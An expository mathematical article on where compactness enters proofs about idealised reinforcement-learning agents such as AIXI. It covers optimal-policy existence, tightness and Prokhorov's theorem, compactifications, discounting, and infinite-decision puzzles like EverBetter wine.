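# Compactness Assumptions in the Theory of Agents: Where They Enter, What Fails Without Them, and What Replaces Them

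## What does compactness do in a theorem about an agent?

Compactness is a property of mathematical spaces that makes an infinite set behave, in some useful respects, like a finite one. Many proofs about idealised agents contain a step that works only if some space is compact. These include proofs that a best policy exists, that an agent can learn every environment in some class, that a system which reasons about itself has a consistent set of beliefs, and that beliefs settle down as evidence comes in. Such proofs often don't mention compactness, because a modest-looking assumption such as "the agent has finitely many actions" already guarantees it. Such an assumption is harmless for a chess program, but an agent that can write messages of any length or face unlimited stakes violates it, and the theorem may then fail.

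### The agent model

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to obtain reward. At each discrete time step, the agent picks an action from a set A, then receives an observation from a set O. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving motors and sending data packets, and observes through cameras and other sensors. A history is a finite or infinite sequence of alternating actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, after each finite history. An environment is a rule that gives the distribution of the next observation after each history and action. Environments may have memory, so a lever could give a reward only if the agent did not pull it last time.

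A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every finite history, which is the product of the probabilities of each action and outcome given what came before it. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two levers, and the left lever pays nothing with probability 0.1. The history "left, nothing" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Preferences enter as a reward at each step, here a number between 0 and 1. Since an infinite sum of rewards may diverge, the agent weights later rewards less. With geometric discounting and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the utility of an infinite history is

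U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. Some authors count losses and minimise.

An agent seldom knows its environment. A Bayesian agent holds a prior, which is a probability distribution over candidate environments. The weighted mixture of the candidates acts as a single environment, so a best policy for the prior is a best policy for the mixture. An agent may also know too little to commit to one distribution. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. The chance of drawing red could be anything from 0 to ¼. This kind of uncertainty can be represented by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A closed set contains the limits of its convergent sequences, and a convex set contains every mixture of its members.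 An agent with a credal set commonly uses the worst-case rule, choosing the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. If the set left out the endpoint 0, a bet on red would have no worst case, because for every chance of red in the set there would be a smaller one.

### Compact and non-compact spaces

On a finite set, every function has a largest value, and every infinite sequence takes some value infinitely often. Both facts can fail on infinite sets. Tao, in *Compactness and Compactification*, describes compact spaces as "almost finite" because similar facts hold on them: every continuous function has a largest value, and every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point of the space. For a metric space, a set with a notion of distance, the second property is the definition of compactness. An equivalent definition is that every open cover (a family of open sets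 that together contain every point) has a finite subcover, meaning finitely many of those sets that together still contain every point.

The closed interval [0, 1] is compact, but the open interval (0, 1) is not, because the sequence ½, ⅓, ¼, … converges to 0, which is outside the interval. The natural numbers are not compact for a different reason. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is, in Tao's phrase, "trying to escape", and there is no nearby missing point for it to converge to. A metric space is compact exactly when it is complete (no limits are missing) and totally bounded (for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it). Under the ordinary distance, the open interval is not complete and the natural numbers are not totally bounded.

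The spaces used to model an open-ended agent mostly fail to be compact in the same way the natural numbers do. They are typically Polish, which means that they are separable (some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point) and that their topology comes from a complete metric. The natural numbers, the real line and the space of infinite sequences over a countably infinite alphabet are all Polish, but none is compact.

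### Four uses in proofs

A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum and minimum. The function x has a largest value on [0, 1] but none on (0, 1), and an agent that names a natural number n and receives 1 − 1/n has no best choice. The proof for the maximum takes points whose values approach the supremum (the least upper bound), extracts a convergent subsequence, and uses continuity to conclude that the function's value at the limit point equals the supremum. Upper semicontinuity, which requires only that the function's value at a limit is never below the limit of its values, is enough for a maximum on a compact set. Lower semicontinuity, which requires that the value is never above that limit, is enough for a minimum.

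Compactness also supplies limits where no sequence obviously converges. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use it for an agent whose discounting changes with age, so that it would later abandon its earlier plans. They treat the agent at each time step as a separate player and look for a policy from which no player can gain by deviating. If rewards stop after step t, the game is effectively finite and such a policy exists. Letting t grow produces an infinite sequence of these policies. Compactness gives a convergent subsequence, and continuity of the value shows that no player can gain by deviating from its limit in the original game. The argument proves that such a policy exists but not that it is unique, because different subsequences can have different limits. In one of their examples, the agent looks only two steps ahead and there are exactly two such policies,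 one collecting a reward of ½ and the other ⅔.

Third, a proof may need uniform continuity, which every continuous function on a compact metric space has. This means that for each tolerance there is a single distance such that any two points within that distance have values within the tolerance. The function 1/x on (0, 1) is continuous but not uniformly continuous, because two points near 0 can be arbitrarily close and still have values that differ by 1. For agents, uniform continuity of utility amounts to a common horizon for each tolerance, a time after which nothing can change the utility of any history by more than that tolerance. Suppose the first observation is a natural number n and utility is 1 or 0 depending on what the agent sees at step n. Utility is continuous because finitely many steps settle it for each history, but no horizon covers all histories because n can be arbitrarily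 large.

Finally, compactness lets us check infinitely many conditions finitely many at a time. If each condition picks out a closed subset of a compact space, and any finitely many of them can be satisfied together, then some point satisfies them all. For example, 0 satisfies every condition "x ≤ 1/n" on [0, 1]. Khatchatourian (2018), in *Tychonoff's theorem, and more on compactness*, gives the standard example of how this fails on the natural numbers. Any finitely many of the sets {n, n+1, n+2, …} share an element, but no natural number belongs to all of them.

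In a metric space, attained extrema, convergent subsequences and the reduction to finitely many conditions are each equivalent to compactness. Uniform continuity is not, since every function on the natural numbers with their usual distance is uniformly continuous, because distinct points are at least 1 apart, yet the space is not compact. When a space isn't compact, each of the three equivalent properties fails in some case, but not necessarily in the case a theorem needs. For example, some continuous function on the space has no maximum, but the theorem's utility function may still have one. A theorem whose proof uses compactness may therefore still hold without it, and showing that it doesn't requires a counterexample.

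### Why finite alphabets make histories and policies compact

Let A and O be finite. Define the distance between two infinite histories as γ to the power t, where t is the first step, counting from 0, at which they differ, so histories are close when they agree for a long time. Take any infinite sequence of histories. Only finitely many action–observation pairs are possible at step 0, so infinitely many histories in the sequence share the same pair there. Among those, infinitely many share the same pair at step 1, and so on. Picking one history from each successive group, always further along the sequence, gives a subsequence whose members agree on longer and longer beginnings. This subsequence converges to the infinite history that has those beginnings.

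This is a special case of Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces, even an infinite one, is compact in the product topology. In that topology, a sequence of histories converges when it converges at each step separately. Compactness fails in the stricter box topology, which can constrain all the steps at once. If each step has two or more possible pairs, there are infinitely many infinite histories, and the box topology makes each one an isolated point. So whether the space of histories is compact depends partly on which histories count as similar.

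The same theorem shows that the space of policies is compact. A deterministic policy chooses one element of A for each finite history, so it is a point in a product of copies of A. A stochastic policy chooses a distribution over A for each history. There are infinitely many such distributions, but they form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which is compact because it is closed and bounded in Euclidean space. Lattimore and Hutter prove the deterministic case directly. They define the distance between two policies as e to the power −T, where T is the first time step at which the policies can disagree, and check that the space is complete and totally bounded. It is totally bounded because there are finitely many deterministic policies for any finite period, though the number grows quickly with the period. With two actions and two observations, the agent must choose after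 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories during its first three steps, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, deterministic policies for that period.

Compactness is of little use here without continuity, which discounting provides. If two histories first differ at step t, their rewards agree before step t, and the rewards from then on have a total weight of (1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …) = γᵗ. Their utilities therefore differ by at most γᵗ, which is the distance between the histories. For γ = 0.9, this weight falls below one per cent after 44 steps. Leike's effective horizon is the number of steps that contains all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Expected utility is also continuous, because two policies that agree for a long time produce the same distribution over early histories, and later steps carry little weight.

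Without discounting, utility can jump at a limit. Suppose utility is 1 if a reward ever arrives and 0 otherwise. The histories in which the first reward arrives at step n converge, as n grows, to the history in which none arrives. Each of these histories has utility 1, but their limit has utility 0. The utility function is lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous, so the theorem that an upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum on a compact set does not apply.

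### Phrases that carry the assumption

Much of the literature states these assumptions in a line of notation. The background section of *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) assumes finite action, observation and reward spaces and sums rewards over a finite horizon. (AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward under a prior covering all computable environments.) *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists a summable discount function, bounded rewards and finite spaces, and its next sentence starts "Therefore an optimal policy exists". Leike goes further under the heading "Implicit Assumptions". He explains that finite sets leave only finitely many deterministic policies that differ in the first t steps, and he suggests compact action and percept spaces as a possible relaxation.

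| Phrase | What it contributes | How an open-ended environment removes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Finite alphabets" or "finite actions" | Compact spaces of histories and policies | The agent can send or read a string of any length in one step |
| "Bounded rewards" | Late rewards matter little, at one rate for all histories | Stakes that double every step cancel a discount factor of ½ |
| "Discounting" or "finite horizon" | Continuous utility | There is no last step, and late rewards count as much as early ones |
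| "A closed set of parameters" | Compactness, if the surrounding space is already compact | The range of hypotheses has no bound: the numbers from 0 upwards form a closed set that is not compact |
| "The minimum over" | A worst case that some member of the set attains | Only a greatest lower bound remains, and perhaps no member reaches it |

These losses differ in severity. Lattimore and Hutter remark that without finite action and observation sets, one would have to settle for policies within ε of the best, and that some of their theorems should still hold with an extra error of that size. They also assume that expected future value shrinks to zero over time, which summable discounting guarantees when rewards are bounded. Without that assumption, even nearly optimal policies may not exist. Actions and observations also play different roles. If O is countably infinite while A stays finite,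 the space of histories is no longer compact, but the space of policies is still compact in the product topology because it is a product of copies of the finite set A.

Leike argues that finite sets are natural because an agent then takes in and emits only a finite amount of information per step. But finite information per step does not imply finite sets, since every finite string carries finite information and there are infinitely many such strings. The assumption requires a single bound that holds for all steps. An agent could meet it by spelling out long messages one character at a time. This restores a finite alphabet, and with it compactness, but adds a history in which the message never ends, which is the limit of ever longer messages. Whether a theorem still holds after this re-encoding depends on whether utility is continuous at that history, and so on how heavily the agent discounts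 the delay.

### Mass that escapes

Beliefs are probability distributions, which need their own notion of a limit. Distributions converge weakly when the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges to its expectation under the limit. For example, the distributions on [0, 1] that put all their probability on 1, ½, ⅓, … converge weakly to the one that puts all its probability on 0, even though each distribution in the sequence gives 0 no probability. If a metric space is compact, so is the space of all probability distributions on it under weak convergence. When the alphabet is finite, the space of infinite histories is compact, so the space of beliefs about those histories is compact too. A credal set over those histories is closed, so it is also compact.

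This fails on the natural numbers. For each natural number n, let Pₙ be the distribution that gives n probability 1, and suppose some subsequence converged weakly to a distribution P. For any number m, the function equal to 1 at m and 0 elsewhere is bounded, and it is continuous because every function on the natural numbers is. Its expectation under Pₙ is 0 once n exceeds m, so P gives m probability 0. Countable additivity, the rule that probabilities of disjoint events add up over infinite sequences of events, then makes the total probability under P equal to 0. But it has to be 1, so no subsequence converges.

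Along the sequence, the probability moves out of every compact set, since a compact set of natural numbers is finite. This is called escape of mass. It can occur when an agent's first observation can be any natural number. Suppose the agent's credal set contains every distribution over that observation, so that the set is closed and convex, and a bet pays 1/n when the observation is n. The expected payoffs under P₁, P₂, P₃, … fall towards 0, but every distribution in the set gives the bet a positive expected payoff, so there is no minimum over the credal set. Mass cannot escape from a family of distributions that is tight, meaning that for every positive tolerance, a single compact set holds all but that much of each member's probability.

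## What are tightness and the other substitutes for compactness?

A proof about beliefs usually needs compactness only to extract a convergent subsequence from a sequence of distributions. A tight family allows this even when the underlying space is not compact. By Prokhorov's theorem (1956), a family of distributions on a Polish space has compact closure under weak convergence exactly when it is tight. Compact closure means that every sequence in the family has a subsequence converging weakly to some distribution, which may lie outside the family. If the family is also closed, the limit lies inside it and the family is compact.

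In Prokhorov's theorem, tightness gives convergent subsequences on any metric space, but the converse uses separability and completeness (*Functional Analysis*, 2021). Agent theory mostly works on Polish spaces, where both directions hold. The distributions on a Polish space also form a Polish space (Sagitov, *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures*, 2020), so the theorem also applies to priors over hypotheses that are themselves distributions.

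### Why a single distribution is always tight

Ulam's theorem states that every probability distribution on a Polish space is tight. On the natural numbers, this holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so finitely many of them add up to more than 0.99. Pakshirajan and Sreehari (2021), in *An expository note on Prohorov metric and Prohorov Theorem*, prove the general case by covering the space with small balls. Because the space is separable, countably many closed balls of radius 1 cover it, so for any ε > 0, finitely many of them hold all but at most ε/2 of the probability. Similarly, finitely many balls of radius ½ hold all but at most ε/4, finitely many of radius ⅓ hold all but at most ε/8, and so on. The points that lie in every one of these finite unions form a closed, totally bounded set, which is compact because the space is complete. This set misses at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + …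 = ε of the probability.

For an agent, the compact set of observations may have to widen over time. Suppose the agent has finitely many actions and observes at each step the number of coin tosses up to the first head, so an observation exceeds n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Some observation will almost surely exceed any fixed bound eventually. But if the bound is t + 8 at step t, counting from 0, the probability of ever exceeding it is at most 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁹ + … = 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The histories that stay within this bound have finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so by Tychonoff's theorem they form a compact set, which has probability over 99%.

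### How the proof of Prokhorov's theorem works

We can prove that a tight sequence of distributions on a separable metric space S has a weakly convergent subsequence by placing S inside a compact space. Every separable metric space has a copy inside the cube of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, which is compact. The distributions on S are also distributions on the cube, so a subsequence converges weakly there. A lemma in *New simple proofs of the Kolmogorov extension theorem and Prokhorov's theorem* (Chin, 2019) shows that the limit gives no probability to points of the cube outside S. For each m, tightness supplies a compact set Kₘ inside S that has probability at least 1 − 1/m under every distribution in the sequence. Kₘ is closed in the cube, and a lower bound on the probability of a closed set carries over to a weak limit. So Kₘ also has probability at least 1 − 1/m under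 the limit, and the union of all the Kₘ, which lies inside S, has probability 1.

Without tightness, a sequence of probability measures can converge in a larger compact space to a limit that puts all its mass on a point outside the original space. For example, if we place each natural number n at 1/n in the interval [0, 1], the point masses on 1, 2, 3, … converge to the point mass on 0, which corresponds to no natural number.

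For the converse, Sagitov takes a family with compact closure and a growing sequence of open sets G₁, G₂, … that together fill the space. Some Gₙ must have probability greater than 1 − ε under every member of the family. Otherwise, for each n, some member Pₙ would give Gₙ probability at most 1 − ε. Some subsequence of the Pₙ would converge to a distribution Q, and because an open set cannot gain probability in a weak limit, Q would also give every Gₙ probability at most 1 − ε. This is impossible because Q's probabilities for the growing sets approach 1. Applying this result to finite unions of ever smaller balls produces one compact set for the whole family, by the same construction as in Ulam's theorem.

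Neither version of the theorem gives a method for finding the compact sets. *Effective weak convergence and tightness of measures in computable Polish spaces* (2024) defines a computable form of tightness and proves a version of Prokhorov's theorem for computable sequences of distributions.

### Checking tightness with moments

The usual test for tightness is a bound on an average. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean at most C is at least c with probability at most C/c. If every distribution in a family on the natural numbers has mean at most 10, each gives probability at most 10/1,000 = 1% to the numbers from 1,000 up. Each therefore gives at least 99% to the numbers below 1,000, which form a finite and hence compact set. For any tolerance ε > 0, the numbers below 10/ε likewise have probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the family, so the family is tight.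 The uniform distributions on 1 to n are not tight, because for any fixed m the numbers from 1 to m have probability m/n, which falls to 0 as n grows.

A family can be tight without passing this test. In an exercise of Sagitov's, the nth distribution puts probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on n², so its mean is n and the means are unbounded. Yet the points 0, 1, 4, 9, …, 10,000 hold at least 99% of the probability in every distribution, since 0 alone holds that much from the hundredth on. The expected square root is (1/n) × n = 1 for every distribution, and this bound does establish tightness. Nendel (2019), in *A note on stochastic dominance and compactness*, proves that a family of distributions on the real line is tight if and only if some nondecreasing function of |x| that grows to infinity has bounded expectation over the family. A convex function works exactly when the means of |x| are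 bounded, so this example needs a non-convex one, such as the square root.

On a general space, the test for tightness uses a nonnegative function φ whose sublevel sets {φ ≤ c} are all compact. If the expectation of φ is at most C for every member of the family, then each member puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on the compact set where φ ≤ C/ε, so the family is tight. *Beginner's guide to Aggregation-Diffusion Equations* (2023) gives this criterion for distributions on Euclidean space. *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Optimal Tracking* (2015) calls φ a "tightness function" and states that the set of distributions with expected φ at most C has compact closure. The expectation is lower semicontinuous because φ is, so this set is also closed and therefore compact. For example, if an agent knows only that a random natural number has mean at most 10, its credal set is compact.

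The set of distributions with mean exactly 10 is not compact. The distributions that put probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on 10n all have mean 10, but they converge to the point mass on 0, which has mean 0. Tightness prevents probability from escaping to infinity, but preserving the mean in the limit requires a stronger condition, uniform integrability.

*A dynamic analytic method for risk-aware controlled martingale problems* (2020) proves that a family of joint distributions is tight when its marginals are, by choosing for each marginal a compact set with probability at most ε/2 outside it. The same argument covers infinite histories if the probability allowed outside the compact set is ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and so on. A family of distributions over histories is therefore tight whenever the distributions of the action and observation at each step are tight, even if the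 compact sets have to grow rapidly from step to step. For example, nonnegative observations meet this condition if their mean at step t is at most 10ᵗ.

In infinite-dimensional spaces, bounding a norm does not guarantee compactness, because balls there are not compact. In the space of square-summable sequences, for example, the points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …), … all have norm 1 and lie √2 apart, so no subsequence converges. *TA Session on tightness of probability measures* (Sorensen, 2024) addresses this by placing the space inside a larger one with a weaker norm, chosen so that sets bounded in the original norm become totally bounded. If the weaker norm weights the nth coordinate by 1/n, for instance, those points converge to 0. However, a utility function that is continuous under the original norm may not be continuous under the weaker one.

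### Lyapunov conditions for processes that never stop

An agent that runs indefinitely produces one distribution over states for each time step, and computing all of them is seldom possible. A Lyapunov condition bounds them using only what happens in one step. In the form that *Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains* (2008) uses, it asks for a nonnegative function V and constants γ < 1 and K such that

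E[V(next state) | current state x] ≤ γV(x) + K.

Applying the inequality t times shows that the expected value of V at time t is at most γᵗV(x₀) + K/(1 − γ), where x₀ is the starting state. If V has compact sublevel sets, this bound implies that the distributions of the state at all times form a tight family.

An exercise in *Ergodic Properties of Markov Processes* (2006) concerns a number that changes at each step from x to αx plus normally distributed noise. If the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, α = 0.9 and V(x) = x², then the expected next value of V is 0.81x² + 1. If the process starts at 0, its expected square therefore never exceeds 1/0.19, or about 5.3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the process is at least 23 away from 0 at any given time is at most 1%. With α = 1, the variance grows by 1 each step, the probability of being in any fixed bounded interval tends to 0,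 and no probability distribution stays unchanged from step to step.

Such an unchanging distribution is called invariant, and the Krylov–Bogoliubov theorem shows that one exists when tightness holds and the transition rule is continuous. Tightness may itself rest on a compactness assumption that is easy to miss. *Invariant Causal Routing for Governing Social Norms in Online Market Economies* (2026), for example, assumes a compact state space in its appendix, and tightness then follows in one line. In a market where wealth has no upper limit, tightness would have to come from a Lyapunov condition instead.

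### Substitutes for other uses of compactness

Tightness is a condition on probability distributions. When a proof uses compactness to search a set of policies or to find a fixed point, a weaker condition other than tightness may suffice.

Total boundedness, which is compactness without completeness, is enough for an approximate search. The covering number of a set at radius r is the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover it. Five closed intervals of radius 0.1 cover (0, 1). If payoffs differ by no more than the distance between choices, trying the five midpoints finds a payoff within 0.1 of the supremum. Covering numbers also measure how many choices the search must try, so they appear in regret bounds for learning agents. An agent with two actions, two observations and γ = 0.9 has a compact set of policies, but getting within 1% of the best utility by listing them means covering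 44 steps. Those steps allow about 10²⁶ decision points and so 2 to the power 10²⁶ deterministic policies, which is far too many to list in practice.

Total boundedness depends on the metric. The positive integers become totally bounded if we define the distance between m and n as |1/m − 1/n|, and the same sequences converge as before. A payoff of 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones is still continuous, but 1,000 and 1,001 are now about one millionth apart and their payoffs still differ by 1, so sampling one member of each small ball no longer bounds the error.

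A space is sigma-compact if it is a countable union of compact sets, as the natural numbers and the real line are. A proof can then treat one compact piece at a time, though usually with a separate constant or rate for each piece. The space of infinite sequences of natural numbers is not sigma-compact. If K₁, K₂, … are compact sets in this space, the ith entries of the sequences in Kᵢ have an upper bound bᵢ, so a sequence whose ith entry exceeds bᵢ for every i lies in none of the sets. Sagitov's proof of Prokhorov's theorem does not need the whole space to be sigma-compact, because a tight family puts all its probability on a countable union of compact sets. The point masses on the natural numbers show that sigma-compactness alone does not prevent escape.

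For fixed points, completeness can replace compactness if the map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. Applying the map repeatedly then converges to a unique fixed point at a known rate. Discounted planning is an example. With γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, 44 rounds of updating a bounded value function leave an error below 1%, however many states there are. On a compact space, bringing any two points closer together is enough to guarantee a fixed point, but without compactness the fixed factor is essential. For example, the map from x to x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards brings any two points closer together but has no fixed point, because it always increases x.

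An upper semicontinuous payoff can attain its maximum even when the whole space is not compact. It is enough that the choices with payoff above some attainable level form a compact set. In the game that pays 1 − 1/n for naming a natural number n, if the agent must also pay n/100, every choice from 99 upwards has a negative payoff. That leaves finitely many candidates, and the best is n = 10, with payoff 0.8.

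The weakest substitute requires only a near-optimal choice. If the payoff is bounded above, one exists for every positive tolerance, with no condition on the space. In the game without the charge, for example, naming 100 comes within 0.01 of the supremum. But someone has to set the tolerance, and near-optimal choices for smaller and smaller tolerances need not converge. If the space is a complete metric space and the payoff is also upper semicontinuous, Ekeland's variational principle gives slightly more. Within distance 1 of any ε-optimal choice, there is a choice at least as good that becomes the unique optimum when ε times the distance from it is subtracted from the payoff.

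### Adding the missing points

Another repair is to enlarge the space until it is compact. The one-point compactification of the natural numbers adds a point ∞, and any sequence that eventually leaves every finite set converges to it. The point masses on 1, 2, 3, … then converge to the point mass on ∞. The bet that pays 1/n on n extends continuously, with a payoff of 0 at ∞, so it now has a worst case. A bet that pays 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd ones has no continuous extension, because its payoffs alternate forever.

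Whether adding ∞ helps depends on what it would represent. If n is the length of a message, ∞ is a message that never ends, as in the character-by-character encoding. If n is a sum of money, ∞ is a sum larger than any finite one. If n is the agent's own choice, the best move in the 1 − 1/n game becomes "name ∞", which is useless to an agent that has to name a finite number.

For histories with a natural-number observation at each step, adding ∞ to the possible observations at every step gives a compact product space. The policy and the environment must then be defined after an observation of ∞, and they may be discontinuous there. Hairer's *Convergence of Markov Processes* (2021) gives a small example of how discontinuity causes trouble on a compact space. A process on [0, 1] halves every positive state and moves from 0 to 1. Its rule is discontinuous at 0, and it has no invariant distribution.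 Making 0 an isolated point restores continuity, but then the states ½, ¼, ⅛, … no longer converge and tightness fails. If the original process stayed at 0 instead of moving to 1, the rule would be continuous and the point mass on 0 would be invariant, though a process that started from a positive state would never reach 0.

The Stone–Čech compactification adds enough points for every bounded continuous function to extend. For the natural numbers, each added point corresponds to a nonprincipal ultrafilter, a consistent set of answers to every yes-or-no question about a number, in which the answer to "is it n?" is no for every n. Some of these points count as even and others as odd, but none is a number that anyone could observe. Proving that they exist requires a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down explicitly. The enlarged space is compact in the sense of open covers,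 but it is not a metric space, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence in it. Proofs that extract subsequences therefore have to use more general kinds of limit.

Finitely additive probability gives the same limits without adding new outcomes. *Functional Analysis* treats a distribution as a functional, a map that assigns each bounded continuous function its expectation. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, any sequence of distributions has a limit that is also a functional on these functions, if we allow the more general kinds of limit. On the natural numbers, the limit functional defines a finitely additive probability. If the sequence is tight, this probability is also countably additive.

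The uniform distributions on 1 to n have limits of this kind. Every limit gives each single number probability 0 and the even numbers probability ½. Different limits give some other sets different probabilities. One example is the set of numbers whose first digit is 1, because its share of the numbers up to n keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as n grows.

Without countable additivity, an agent that maximises expected utility can be indifferent between a sure gain and nothing. Under any of these limits, for example, the bet that pays 1/n has expectation 0, although it pays a positive amount whatever n is. Averaging in stages can also give contradictory answers. Suppose an agent will observe two numbers, m and n, and each has such a distribution whatever the value of the other. For any fixed m, the probability that n is larger than m is 1, because only finitely many values of n are not.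 For any fixed n, the probability that n is larger than m is 0, because only finitely many values of m are smaller than n. The agent's probability that n is larger is therefore 1 if it averages over n first and 0 if it averages over m first.

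## When does a best policy exist?

An agent with a countably additive prior avoids these contradictions, because the order in which it averages over variables doesn't change the expectation of a bounded utility. If the agent also discounts future rewards and has finitely many actions and observations, it has a best policy.

### The proof for an agent with one prior

Let the prior cover a countable class of environments, and let V(π) be the expected utility of a policy π under this prior. We need to consider only deterministic policies. Following a stochastic policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic one at random before the start, and the average of V over such a draw cannot exceed its supremum over deterministic policies.

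Call that supremum V*. For each n, pick a policy πₙ with V(πₙ) > V* − 1/n. The space of policies is compact, so some subsequence converges to a policy π. For every t, π agrees with infinitely many of the πₙ for the first t steps. Two policies that agree for t steps have expected utilities within γᵗ of each other in every environment, so their averages over the prior are also within γᵗ of each other. Hence V(π) > V* − 1/n − γᵗ for infinitely many n. Letting n grow, and then t, gives V(π) ≥ V*, so π is a best policy.

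The class of environments does not have to be compact, because the bound γᵗ is the same for every environment in it. The same argument works whether the prior covers two environments or all computable ones.

This π is best when judged from the start. Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy also acts optimally after every history it can reach, since otherwise better actions there would raise its value. It may do anything after histories it cannot reach, but the agent can fix this by choosing the best action separately after each one.

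### What the literature on AIXI assumes

Leike's list of implicit assumptions includes bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward), and a computable discount function. The existence of an optimal policy does not depend on the last assumption, which he needs for his later results on how hard optimal policies are to compute.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also assumes finite sets. It proves that an agent can become nearly optimal by predicting its own returns, without a model of the environment. The agent explores by sometimes picking an action uniformly at random, so at every step each action has probability at least τ/|A|, where τ is the exploration rate and |A| the number of actions. A countably infinite set of actions has no uniform distribution, and any distribution on it gives some actions arbitrarily small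 probability. Extending the theorem to infinite action sets would therefore take more than a proof that a best policy exists.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow any continuous utility function on histories in place of AIXI's discounted rewards. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so Wyeth and Hutter also assign utilities to histories that end. If we mark the end with an extra symbol, repeated forever, the alphabet stays finite and the space of histories stays compact. Continuity then requires the utility of a long terminated history to be close to that of any infinite history that extends it. An optimal policy exists for any such continuous utility function, by compactness and an argument like Lattimore and Hutter's.

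Upper semicontinuity would be enough for a best policy to exist. Suppose utility is 1 if a disaster never happens and 0 otherwise. If histories without a disaster converge, their limit has no disaster either, because a disaster would have to occur at some finite step. This utility is therefore upper semicontinuous, so an agent with finite alphabets has a best policy for avoiding disaster even without discounting. The earlier utility, which is 1 if a reward ever arrives, is only lower semicontinuous, and an agent with that utility may have no best policy.

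### Too many actions, or too much time

An agent that names a natural number n and receives 1 − 1/n has no best policy, because naming n + 1 always yields more. Neither discounting nor better information would help, since the agent makes a single decision and knows every payoff exactly. The payoff is continuous, but the policy space is not compact, because the sequence "name 1", "name 2", ... has no convergent subsequence.

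A best policy can fail to exist even when the space of policies is compact. Suppose the agent has only two actions, wait and collect. Collecting at step n gives a one-time, undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/(n+1), and never collecting gives 0. The policies "collect at step n" converge to "never collect", because they agree with it until step n. Their values rise towards 1, but the limit has value 0, so the value is not upper semicontinuous and no policy attains the supremum. Wyeth and Hutter use almost the same example to show why they require continuity. The same values arise if collecting at step n produces a fixed prize with probability 1 − 1/(n+1) and the agent cares only whether the prize ever arrives.

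Discounting restores the optimum. Leaving out the constant factor 1 − γ, the value of collecting at step n is γⁿ × n/(n+1).

| Collect at step | Value without discounting | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.317 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the best time to collect is n = 3. In general, waiting from step n to step n+1 increases the discounted value exactly when n(n+2) is less than γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, the agent waits until step 31, for a value of about 0.939. As γ approaches 1, the best collection time grows without bound, so the best policies converge to never collecting, which yields no reward. A designer therefore can't find a good undiscounted policy by taking the limit of the discounted optima.

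This example also exposes a gap in an existence theorem. Lattimore and Hutter allow discount weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting at all, if for each policy the expected reward after step t tends to 0 as t grows. The undiscounted collection problem meets that condition, because the agent gets no reward after it collects and none at all if it never collects, but the problem has no optimal policy. Their proof of continuity compares two policies that agree up to step t, then lets t grow as if both policies stayed fixed, although the second has to change with t. The proof works if the expected reward after step t tends to 0 uniformly across policies. Bounded rewards and summable discount weights, which are the usual assumptions, guarantee this.

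An agent may also delay forever when a best plan exists at every step. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and faces the same rising payoffs. At first it can collect ½ now or ⅔ at the next step, so it waits. It faces the same kind of choice at every later step, so it keeps waiting and collects nothing. Each plan is optimal by the standard the agent uses when it makes the plan, but that standard changes at the next step. Compactness doesn't prevent this. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, at each age, its discount weights for the remaining steps are a constant multiple of the weights it originally gave those steps.

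### Puzzles about infinite decisions

Philosophers have studied the same discontinuity in thought experiments. In John Pollock's EverBetter wine puzzle (1983), an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves forever and must decide when to drink it. This is the undiscounted collection problem. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, cite it as a relative of their own puzzle about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After each day in Hell, God repeats the offer, adding the new days in Heaven to those already owed. Each deal gains the man a net day in Heaven, so he accepts every one and stays in Hell forever.

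Discounting fixes this case too. Let a day in Hell be worth −1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Heaven +1, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. Accepting two deals and then stopping gives two days in Hell, worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, followed by four in Heaven, worth 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 ≈ 2.79, for a total of about 0.89. Accepting one deal or three gives a total of about 0.71.

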